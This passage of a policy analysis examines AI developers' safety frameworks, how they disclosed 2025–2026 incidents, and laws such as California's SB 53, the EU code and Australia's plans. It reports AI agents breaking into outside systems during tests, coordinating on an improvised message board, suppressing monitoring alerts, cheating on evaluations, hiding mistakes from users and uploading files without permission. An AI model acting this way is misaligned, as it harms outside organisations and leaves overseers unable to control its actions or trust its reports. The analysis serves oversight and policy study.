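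The smaller figure may be the right one for deciding whether a single release makes an attack more likely. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, strict safeguards on one more model achieve little. But if every developer reasons this way, each careless release makes the next seem less dangerous, and no single company appears responsible for the total risk. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

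These clauses also make separate frameworks less independent than they look. If one company releases a powerful model with poor safeguards, several others may relax theirs at once, even if they use different methods and have never agreed on a standard. A shared minimum standard would reduce this risk by limiting how weak the first company's safeguards could be. It would have to cover every developer with a capable enough model, because one company outside the rules could be enough to trigger the clauses.

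### What a framework can't show about conduct

One developer can publish an excellent framework and ignore it, while another can take precautions that it never promised. The first would score higher in a comparison of the texts, although the second might be safer.

Even basic facts about how a company carries out its framework can be disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for its Preparedness Framework in July 2026, but OpenAI said the team still existed. The framework's text was the same either way, so to settle the matter an outsider would need to know who now did the team's work, how much time they had and whether they could stop a release.

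Decisions to pause have been equally hard to predict from the frameworks. In 2026, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety. It said this hurt its competitive position and complained that it didn't know whether other developers applied comparable standards. Its framework allowed it to consider a rival's weaker safeguards, yet it stopped without waiting for others. Months after narrowing its promise to pause, Anthropic postponed the initial training of new models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

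Frameworks are still useful for judging developers' conduct because they give outsiders something to compare it with. If a developer promises to run a test before every release, an auditor can ask for the dates and results. A promise only to act "as appropriate" is much harder to check, since almost anything the developer does will fit it.

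## What AI developers disclosed about their failures in 2025 and 2026

Outsiders can learn more about a developer's conduct from its failures than from its framework, if they hear about those failures. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during training or testing. The table shows when each case happened and how it became public. All dates are in 2026, and a blank means the date is unknown.

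| Case | Event | Developer knew | Victims or authorities told | Published | First to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI | The victim |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
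| Google, three companies | May | Late July | | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal |
| Meta | | | | August | Meta |
| OpenAI, RubyGems software repository | May | | | By 16 September | Outside parties |
| OpenAI, dormant German wiki | Spring | | | Early September | Reuters |

### How long developers took to tell anyone

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) first made the intrusion public. The company had detected it without outside help and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose AI agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July prompted an investigation, which linked OpenAI's agents to the breach on 20 July. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July.

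People at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool flagged related activity on 27 June, and OpenAI's technical report says that on-call staff judged it unnecessary to stop the evaluation. When a more serious security incident followed on 5 July, the leaders in charge of the response didn't know about the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

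The table gives 20 July as the date OpenAI knew, because that is when it linked its agents to the breach at Hugging Face. If the count starts in late May, OpenAI had about six weeks in which it might have prevented the breach. A rule that starts a deadline when a developer "becomes aware" of a failure therefore has to specify whose awareness counts.

Disclosure took much longer in the Medicare case. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into an Australian government portal for health statistics and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament. The company didn't email the agency that runs the portal until 10 September, 84 days after the breach and at least 29 days after recording it. OpenAI found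 no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling the agency. He conceded that it should have done so much sooner, even with partial information. The government was slow too. OpenAI's email sat unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox for public tip-offs, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it.

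Anthropic responded quickly once it checked its records. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began the search on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day. It contacted the victims on 27 July and published its account on 30 July, although it had still not reached one of them. The earliest incident dated from April, so Anthropic had overlooked it for about three months. The two victims it reached had not noticed the incidents either.

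Google learned in late July that Gemini had breached three outside companies, but it didn't disclose this publicly for about seven weeks. It did so only after The Wall Street Journal asked about the breaches, according to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*. By then Google had told the three companies and the federal authorities, but it isn't clear when.

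OpenAI reported fastest when the victim had already published an account of the attack and the police might have traced it. It took much longer to report the Medicare breach, which Kwon agreed might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. This fits the earlier model, in which a developer has less reason to report a failure that others are unlikely to discover. But the model doesn't explain why OpenAI told the agency at all. Perhaps OpenAI wanted the agency to fix the flaw, or expected the breach to leak because so many employees had worked on the review. Anthropic also reported promptly when its victims knew nothing, although journalists were looking for similar cases at the time.

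### One faulty test at four companies

Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all hired the same testing firm, Irregular, and all four had breaches during its tests. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies on a closed network, but the network was connected to the internet. In at least one test each at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the fictional target shared its name with a real company or website, and the model attacked the real one. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that an Irregular spokesperson confirmed that the same security issues caused the Google incident and those at other developers.

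This was a correlated failure even though each company had its own safety framework. Developers that write separate policies can still depend on the same supplier, so their tests are less independent than their frameworks.

The shared supplier also made it easier to warn developers. Irregular says it notified all relevant developers in late July, which presumably included Meta. If someone had noticed the open connection after Anthropic's first incident in April, Irregular could have closed it before Google's model used it in May. An agreement to share information wouldn't have prevented the May incident, because nobody had noticed the connection by then.

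Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found unauthorised access in six. A random check of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of finding at least one of the six, and reaching a 95% chance would have required checking about 55,000. Occasional spot checks were therefore unlikely to catch the problem. An automatic alarm for any connection to the outside world could have caught it the first time.

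### Whether one disclosure led to others

Hugging Face's notice came before OpenAI's admission. Anthropic's admission followed nine days after OpenAI's, and Meta's and Google's came later. The order alone doesn't show that each disclosure prompted the next. AI models had become much better at hacking during the year, so several developers could have independently discovered similar incidents at about the same time.

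The evidence that one developer's disclosure prompted another's review is strongest for Anthropic. The company says it began its review in response to OpenAI's disclosure, and it started two days afterwards. Within a day it found incidents that it had missed since April, so it had lacked a reason to search its records. Anthropic had little to gain by inventing this explanation, since it amounts to admitting that a competitor's accident made it check its own tests.

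OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review of its records prompted by its first discovery, which involved Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI has since extended the review back to November 2025.

The link is less certain for Google. Irregular told Google about the breaches after the Hugging Face case became public, and probably after Anthropic had contacted Irregular on 27 July. Anthropic's search therefore likely led to Google's discovery, but neither Google nor Irregular has confirmed this. Google published because a journalist asked questions. It had known for weeks that competitors were disclosing similar cases but had not disclosed its own. One company's openness can therefore help others discover their failures without persuading them to publish.

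Disclosing second may also do less damage to a company's reputation. In its account, Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing and then listed several ways in which its own incidents were less alarming. For example, Anthropic's models had used a connection that someone left open, while OpenAI's had exploited an unknown software flaw. The first company to disclose a new kind of failure can't make such a comparison. This supports the earlier argument for requiring developers to report at the same time, so that none has to go first.

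### Failures that developers thought too minor to report

Google and Anthropic had similar incidents in the same firm's tests but made opposite decisions about disclosing them. Google told The Wall Street Journal that the breaches didn't warrant disclosure because the model had done no damage and had stopped once it detected that it was inside a real company. Google also didn't regard the breaches as misalignment, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

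The two companies' cases differed in some ways. One of Anthropic's models carried on after recognising that its target was real, and gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data. Another released malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. In a third case that Anthropic published, the model stopped by itself, much as Google's had. Google compared what happened to a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws. The comparison is weak because companies that offer bounties have agreed to let people attack them.

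OpenAI made a similar distinction about the German wiki, which its agents had taken over in the spring. Its officials knew about the takeover but chose not to disclose it, according to Reuters reporting in The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The company later said the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. Other developers might still have wanted to know that the behaviour had recurred in a new place.

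On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and reports on six cases in which a model had acted against its instructions. Some models had hidden mistakes from users, and others had uploaded files to the internet so they could cite them as sources. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* notes that the company admitted its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

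Under the new policy, any employee can flag a case for review. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a little more investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no fixed timetable. They include those that affect outsiders, for which OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The timetable is therefore strictest for the least serious cases. The Medicare breach, which OpenAI had reported to the agency six days earlier, wasn't among the six.

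OpenAI said the industry had no explicit standard for disclosing misalignment and hoped its policy would be a first step towards one, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. But OpenAI had already signed a European code with deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that reports under that code go to the authorities, not to the public.

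With a shared definition, Google and Anthropic would not have made different decisions. For example, developers could agree to report any unauthorised access to an outsider's system, whether or not it did damage and whatever the model appeared to believe. This rule would cover nearly every case in the table, and developers would not have to decide whether a model was misaligned, a question the companies answer differently in their own accounts.

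### When secrecy protects people

Unpatched weaknesses are a good reason to delay publication. When OpenAI emailed the Australian agency, the Medicare portal was still online and vulnerable. If OpenAI had published the details that day, other attackers could have used them. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September, which largely removed this reason for delay.

But this reason can't justify the four weeks before the email. Telling the agency privately would have exposed nobody, and the delay left the portal open to anyone else who found the same flaw. Even when a developer has good grounds to keep a weakness from the public, it almost never has good grounds to keep it from the only organisation that can fix it.

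Victims may also want secrecy. The agency's head of cybersecurity wrote on 18 September that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. The Business Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to Australian AI inquiry days after Medicare breach* reports that the prime minister announced the breach on 24 September. The agency needed time to check its logs, but ministers' staff were also discussing how to handle the media. A victim's embarrassment can delay a warning just as a developer's can, so a rule that lets victims veto publication would need a time limit.

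Anthropic explained what had gone wrong while protecting the victims' privacy. It withheld their names and most of the transcripts, and promised a lightly redacted version of one. Google also withheld the victims' names, but declined to say which version of its model was involved. It's hard to see how naming the version would have identified a victim or helped an attacker.

Dangerous biological detail needs different treatment because nobody can patch it. A description of a website flaw does little harm once the owner has fixed it, but instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous remain useful to an attacker for years. If a developer finds that a certain phrasing gets such instructions past its filter, it could tell the public how many attempts succeeded and whether it has fixed the filter, and share the wording only with other developers whose models might have the same weakness.

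Commercial reasons, such as fear of lawsuits or of helping competitors, are harder to identify because companies seldom admit to them. One test is whether the developer could have left out the sensitive part and published the rest. In most of the 2026 cases, the developer could have given the date, the number of victims and the general cause within days of fixing the problem. When a developer publishes none of this, security and privacy are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

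### Sharing before anyone is harmed

Developers can also look for failures in each other's models before they cause damage. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, and both published their findings in August. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other could see how the model itself behaved.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models in simulated situations to see whether they would flatter users, help with dangerous requests or try to avoid being shut down. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. Every model from both companies except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users.

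In OpenAI's tests, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed a developer's instructions well when a user's request conflicted with them, but were worse than OpenAI's reasoning models at resisting some attempts to talk them out of their safety rules. On difficult factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often and made more false statements.

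That last result shows what a company can miss when it tests its models without another company's help. The Claude models look better if a developer counts only false statements, while OpenAI's look better if it counts only unanswered questions. Each company could see from the other's results what it had gained and given up.

The comparison was rough because each company knew its own models better and had built its tests around them. Both also tested models that were already on sale, so the exercise could at best prevent later harm. OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the results came out, so it is hard to know what the company changed because of them. Regular mutual testing under a new body would be much harder to arrange than this pilot between two willing companies.

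The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, announced in March 2025 that all its members had signed a broader agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models or safeguards, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Because members share this in confidence, they can include details that would be dangerous to publish.

Confidentiality also makes the agreement hard to judge. Outsiders can't count the warnings members have exchanged or find out whether anyone acted on them. The 2026 incidents are a partial test, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Forum. Anthropic said OpenAI's public post prompted its review, and Google heard about its breaches from Irregular. Neither company mentioned a warning through the Forum. Members may still have exchanged useful information there, but on the available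 evidence, a public admission and a shared supplier did more to spread this warning than the Forum.

### What outside investigators added

OpenAI published its technical account of the Hugging Face case on 26 August, after asking the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings. METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy, published a separate report on the agents' behaviour the same day. METR counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages, of which about 700 joined the attack.

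The two accounts differ in emphasis. OpenAI named agents' attempts to cheat by looking up solutions as a primary driver, though it also described agents that already had an answer and kept going because they thought the test required more. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Another developer that had read only OpenAI's summary might have concentrated on hiding the answers better, which wouldn't stop agents that already have the answer but think the test requires more.

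An outside report of this kind still depends on what the developer hands over. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a review in which METR would have access to all the transcripts of its incidents. If the investigators receive only those transcripts, they can correct the developer's explanation of the incidents it found, but they can't discover the ones it missed. To find those, they would need to search the complete records or at least choose a random sample themselves.

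### Failures missing from the record

Every case in the table eventually became public, so the table can't show how often developers fail or how often they keep quiet. By the Australian hearing in October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents. The public has heard about only a few of the incidents. Many may be trivial, and a single incident can affect several organisations, but outsiders can't check how serious the incidents were or how many there were.

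The delays in the table are also too short to be typical. In the four cases with known dates, 1, 6, about 43 and about 50 days passed between the developer learning of the incident and anyone publishing it, counting OpenAI's own post as publication in the Hugging Face case. The median is about three and a half weeks. If developers have kept just four more incidents secret for longer than 50 days, the median for all eight is more than seven weeks.

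Developers that search harder for failures will also look worse. OpenAI said it was spending over $500,000 a day to have AI models review about 50 petabytes of data for signs of misalignment. A company that spends nothing on this may have no incidents to report. OpenAI has the most entries in the table, but that could be because its models misbehave more, it runs more of them, it has searched more thoroughly, or journalists cover it more. The number of known failures is a poor way to rank companies, as it was for Edmondson's hospital units.

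Searches also tend to find more of the kinds of failure people already know about. After the Hugging Face case, Anthropic looked for models that had reached the internet from a closed test, and it found some. That search wouldn't have found a model that did badly on a test to hide its abilities. The record therefore probably overrepresents failures that resemble the first famous one.

Developers could make their disclosures easier to compare by always publishing how many runs they searched, what they searched for, and how many incidents they found. Anthropic did this when it reported incidents in six of 141,006 runs. Even a search that found nothing would then be informative. By the rule of three, a developer that thoroughly checked 141,006 similar runs and found no incidents could put the rate below about 1 in 47,000. OpenAI warned that its six reports don't indicate how often misalignment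 occurs.

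## Laws that let each developer write its own framework

Until recently, AI developers decided for themselves whether to publish a safety framework or report a failure. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now impose such duties on the largest developers. These laws all let developers choose most of their own safety methods, so publishing a framework becomes common, but the frameworks still differ between developers.

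| Law | What is common | What each developer decides | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it, report on each new model, report critical incidents | Capability thresholds, tests and safeguards | From January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar duties, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents | Much the same | From January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | Much the same | Audits from 2028 |
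| EU code of practice | Assess four named dangers, send the EU's AI Office a framework and a report on each model | How much risk is acceptable, and how to measure and reduce it | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

The dates for the three states come from a summary by Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. Illinois was the first state to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The European code is voluntary, but developers must still meet the duties it covers under the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs can use the code to show that it complies, and one that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, has to show this in some other way.

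Most duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. Each company must write a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including thresholds, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. A California State Assembly analysis noted that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A developer that seldom uses outside assessors could arguably comply by saying so.

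The law is stricter about revisions. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. That should make it harder to weaken a promise without anyone noticing, although the law doesn't require a list of every change. If the developer redacts something, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

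Reporting rules differ more than the frameworks do.

| | Who receives incident reports | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
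| EU | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum European fine is $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million, about what OpenAI said it spent every two days searching its own records for misalignment. If a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that someone will discover a failure it hid, a $1 million fine adds only $200,000 to the expected cost of hiding it.

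Incident reports remain mostly confidential. European officials have to protect confidential information, and California exempts the reports from its public records law. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary that combines and anonymises them. NASA can keep a pilot's report anonymous because there are thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. A summary detailed enough to help other developers fix a flaw might therefore identify the company that reported it. California's law does more to help officials detect problems than to share information about them with developers. Officials can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but the law creates no channel for warning other developers.

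### Why legislators left the methods open

Anthropic argued for this design in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025). It said that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months, and that agreed standards could take years to develop. In the meantime, it wanted the law to require large developers to publish their frameworks. Anthropic had an interest in rules that let it keep its own methods, but its point about speed is sound. If a regulator had set a capture-the-flag score as the limit in August 2025, when OpenAI's best model scored 27%, the test would have been nearly exhausted by the end of the year.

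In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe an evidence dilemma in which legislators may entrench policies that don't work if they act early, but leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the legislature drew on. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for leaving room for experimentation.

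*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) examines when such a law should move from principles to rules. A principle states a goal, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", while a rule specifies an action, such as running a particular evaluation with a set protocol. Developers know what rules require of them, and regulators can enforce rules cheaply, but rules go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles last longer and suit a regulator that doesn't yet know which behaviour would achieve its goal, but they cost more to enforce.

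Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles and probably moving towards rules later. They base this on seven assumptions:

- the risks are poorly understood and change quickly;
- many safety practices are immature;
- developers are best placed to invent better ones;
- developers' incentives don't match the public interest;
- regulators have limited expertise and information;
- regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules;
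- developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

If some of these assumptions are wrong, more rules might be better. Schuett and colleagues also say that the right level of detail can differ between requirements, so a regulator doesn't have to wait until all seven have changed. Evidence on biological risk is still too limited for a numerical rule. Monitoring a model during tests is a much more mature practice, and the break-ins of 2026 showed what happens without it. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. A developer's request for a specific rule about its own tests makes it hard to argue that the practice is too new to prescribe.

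SB 53 fits the fourth assumption least well. Because developers' incentives differ from the public's, Schuett and colleagues want regulators and outside parties to supervise closely how developers apply the principles, and they want governments to build the ability to do this urgently. California followed their advice on flexibility more fully than their advice on supervision.

### Developers that set their own pass mark

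SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own safety promises, however strict or lax they are, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises strong safeguards for any model that completes 10% of simulated network intrusions, and another sets its limit at 50%. If each builds a model that completes 30%, the first breaks the law by releasing its model without those safeguards, while the second can legally release its model without them.

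Developers can also separate what they promise the public from what they promise the state. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A company may reasonably want to try ambitious commitments without risking a fine each time one proves unworkable. But a reader who knows only the voluntary policy may overestimate what the state can enforce. The ban on misleading statements about risk management covers both documents, which limits how far a company can exploit the difference.

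Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, objects that developers largely decide how to evaluate their models, which thresholds justify release and what outsiders learn. He wants legally enforceable standards instead. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance, so the state depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's new whistleblower protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Other employees must rely on California's older, more general protections.

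The European code addresses part of this objection without prescribing a method. Every signatory has to assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic dropped cyberattacks from its own thresholds and OpenAI dropped manipulation, but a signatory can't drop either from its European assessment. Each signatory still decides how much of each risk to accept.

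### Verifiers that compete with each other

An outside auditor would help make developers follow their frameworks, but wouldn't necessarily raise the standards those frameworks set. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, makes this point about a federal law that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. The proposed yearly audit would test whether a developer follows its own framework, but not whether its published report is complete or its redactions are justified. If Illinois's audits work the same way, a developer with a weak framework could pass every year.

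*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes a more ambitious design. A government would set a required result, such as a maximum rate of successful misuse, and license private regulators to achieve it. Each developer would have to hire one of them. The regulators would compete to find cheaper or better ways of achieving that result, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that fell short.

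This arrangement sets a common minimum standard but allows different methods of meeting it, and leaves much of the experimenting to the verifiers. A verifier with three clients can compare their safeguards and apply lessons from one to another, as INPO's visiting engineers did for nuclear plants. The arrangement could also reduce the dependence on one supplier that exposed four developers to the same faulty test in 2026. The government must still be able to tell whether a verifier is achieving the required result. It could use a few thousand test requests to check a filter that blocks common misuse, but rare catastrophes might not occur for years even if the verifier were ineffective.

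The version of California's SB 813 that State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 would have the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. A certified developer would gain a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage that its model had caused. Such a defence gives developers a reason to seek certification voluntarily, but it also makes a certificate from a lenient body more valuable.

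The main danger of letting developers choose their verifiers is that the verifiers will be lenient. Suppose a verifier has a licence worth 40 and earns 5 a year from a client that would leave after a harsh report. If there is a 10% chance that the government discovers what a lenient report left out and withdraws the licence, leniency costs the verifier 4 on average and saves it 5. If the government rechecks enough reports to raise the chance to 15%, leniency costs 6 on average and no longer pays. The temptation is unusually strong in AI because verifiers have so few potential clients. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States, so a verifier that lost one could lose most of its income.

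An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how unreliable audits can be when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Pollution auditors hired this way by industrial plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues changed the system for a random selection of 473 plants, as they report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013). They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. The auditors became 80% less likely to report a plant falsely as compliant, and the plants cut their pollution.

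The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. Evaluating an AI system also takes more judgement than measuring a chimney's emissions, so the results are harder to recheck. Still, the Gujarat remedy doesn't require a single method of evaluation. A government could license four AI verifiers, each with its own method, assign them to developers at random, and pay them from a levy on the industry. The verifiers would then compete for licences and reputation, but not for the goodwill of the companies they examine.

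How the government pays verifiers also matters. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled a regulatory market and warned against paying private regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. In their model, developers learn to adjust to how hard regulators look, so regulators earn fewer rewards and stop investing in better methods. The researchers favoured paying regulators by default and withholding payment when the government finds that they missed something they should have caught, which again requires someone to recheck the regulators' work.

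Khan suggests that with so few developers, a government-run assessor could be quicker to set up and more independent than a new private industry. But a single assessor would bring back the risk of correlated failure.

### What the laws have produced so far

The first big test of SB 53 exposed a gap in its definitions. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the attack didn't meet the threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts. The first two, stolen model weights and loss of control of a model, count only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The third covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth can cover a near miss,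 and it requires a model to deceive its own developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

An agent can break into another company and cause modest damage without its developer having to report it, so the definition leaves out most near misses. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a catastrophe, such as a model acting on its own without a user's request. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill. The European code is also broader on this point and gives developers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches.

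Californians can't yet see how many incidents developers have reported, because the state's first summary isn't due until 2027. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal for developers and the public. As of early December 2026, no penalties under SB 53 and no fines or incident counts under the European code are publicly known. Nobody can yet say whether these laws have made developers safer or more candid.

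California has sued OpenAI, but the caption of its complaint cites older laws. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. His office had announced a subpoena in September in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta wants a court to order changes to how OpenAI works and make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also seeks penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every proven violation.

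The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly reported 27 such incidents by then, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI had publicly disclosed at most about a third of them, and the public learned the larger number from the complaint rather than from a framework or a transparency report. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents. No court has tested these allegations, and OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has found.

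### Protecting companies that report

Bonta's case draws partly on what OpenAI chose to publish. The complaint cites the company's announcement that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its research report finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that they should publish less, or just as reasonably that silence is dangerous, since the complaint also attacks OpenAI for what it withheld. SB 53 doesn't settle whether publishing less is safer, because it keeps incident reports from the public but doesn't stop the attorney general from using them against the company that filed them.

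On 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced that it would legislate mandatory safety standards for developers of the most advanced models, with a new regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties: developers would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and respond to updated standards. Like the American laws, the plan would require each developer to have a framework, but the updated standards could become much more specific. The announcement did not include a draft bill, a start date or a definition of an incident.

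On the same day, the government released and accepted 18 recommendations from its review of the Medicare breach. One was to explore protections for companies that report incidents and vulnerabilities. These would be modelled on Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict how the authorities can use information against a company that volunteered it. A parliamentary committee had already recommended extending those rules to AI developers. The government didn't mention the protections when it announced the new standards, so it is unclear whether they will become law.

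Limited use is narrower than immunity because a regulator can still punish the failure using evidence from other sources, as the FAA can with pilots. For AI failures, there may be no other sources. The agency learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI's own email, and the records that explained the breach belonged to OpenAI. Protecting the report could therefore shield the company from any penalty, unless the regulator can demand those records independently. A deadline would limit how much the regulator gives up. Pilots must file within ten days to keep their protection, and under the same condition OpenAI would have had no protection, because it took 84 days to tell the agency.

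The protection would also have to extend to mandatory reports. If it applies only to voluntary ones, a developer that is unsure whether it must report a near miss can't tell whether its report will be used against it. Australia's review recommended covering near misses as well as incidents, which would fill the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed in California.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

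In 2026 Anthropic moved some way from its 2025 position. According to Khan, in June it proposed a testing regime like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. By early November it had shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early, private draft that competes with several other proposals. None of the federal proposals has become law.

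In ordinary cases, the draft would still let large developers write their own safety plans. They would have to publish those plans, test their models and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. But outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer, and an evaluator that found an imminent risk of the listed kinds would have to tell the department within 72 hours. That duty gives evaluators a reason not to be lenient. The duty would work better if the department also chose the evaluators or rechecked their work.

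The government could stop a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. The department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Baker Botts notes that no disclosed incident has caused harm on that scale. But the test concerns foreseeable risk, so a small break-in could still be evidence that a larger one was likely. A judge would need an agreed way to estimate that risk, and none exists for biological weapons.

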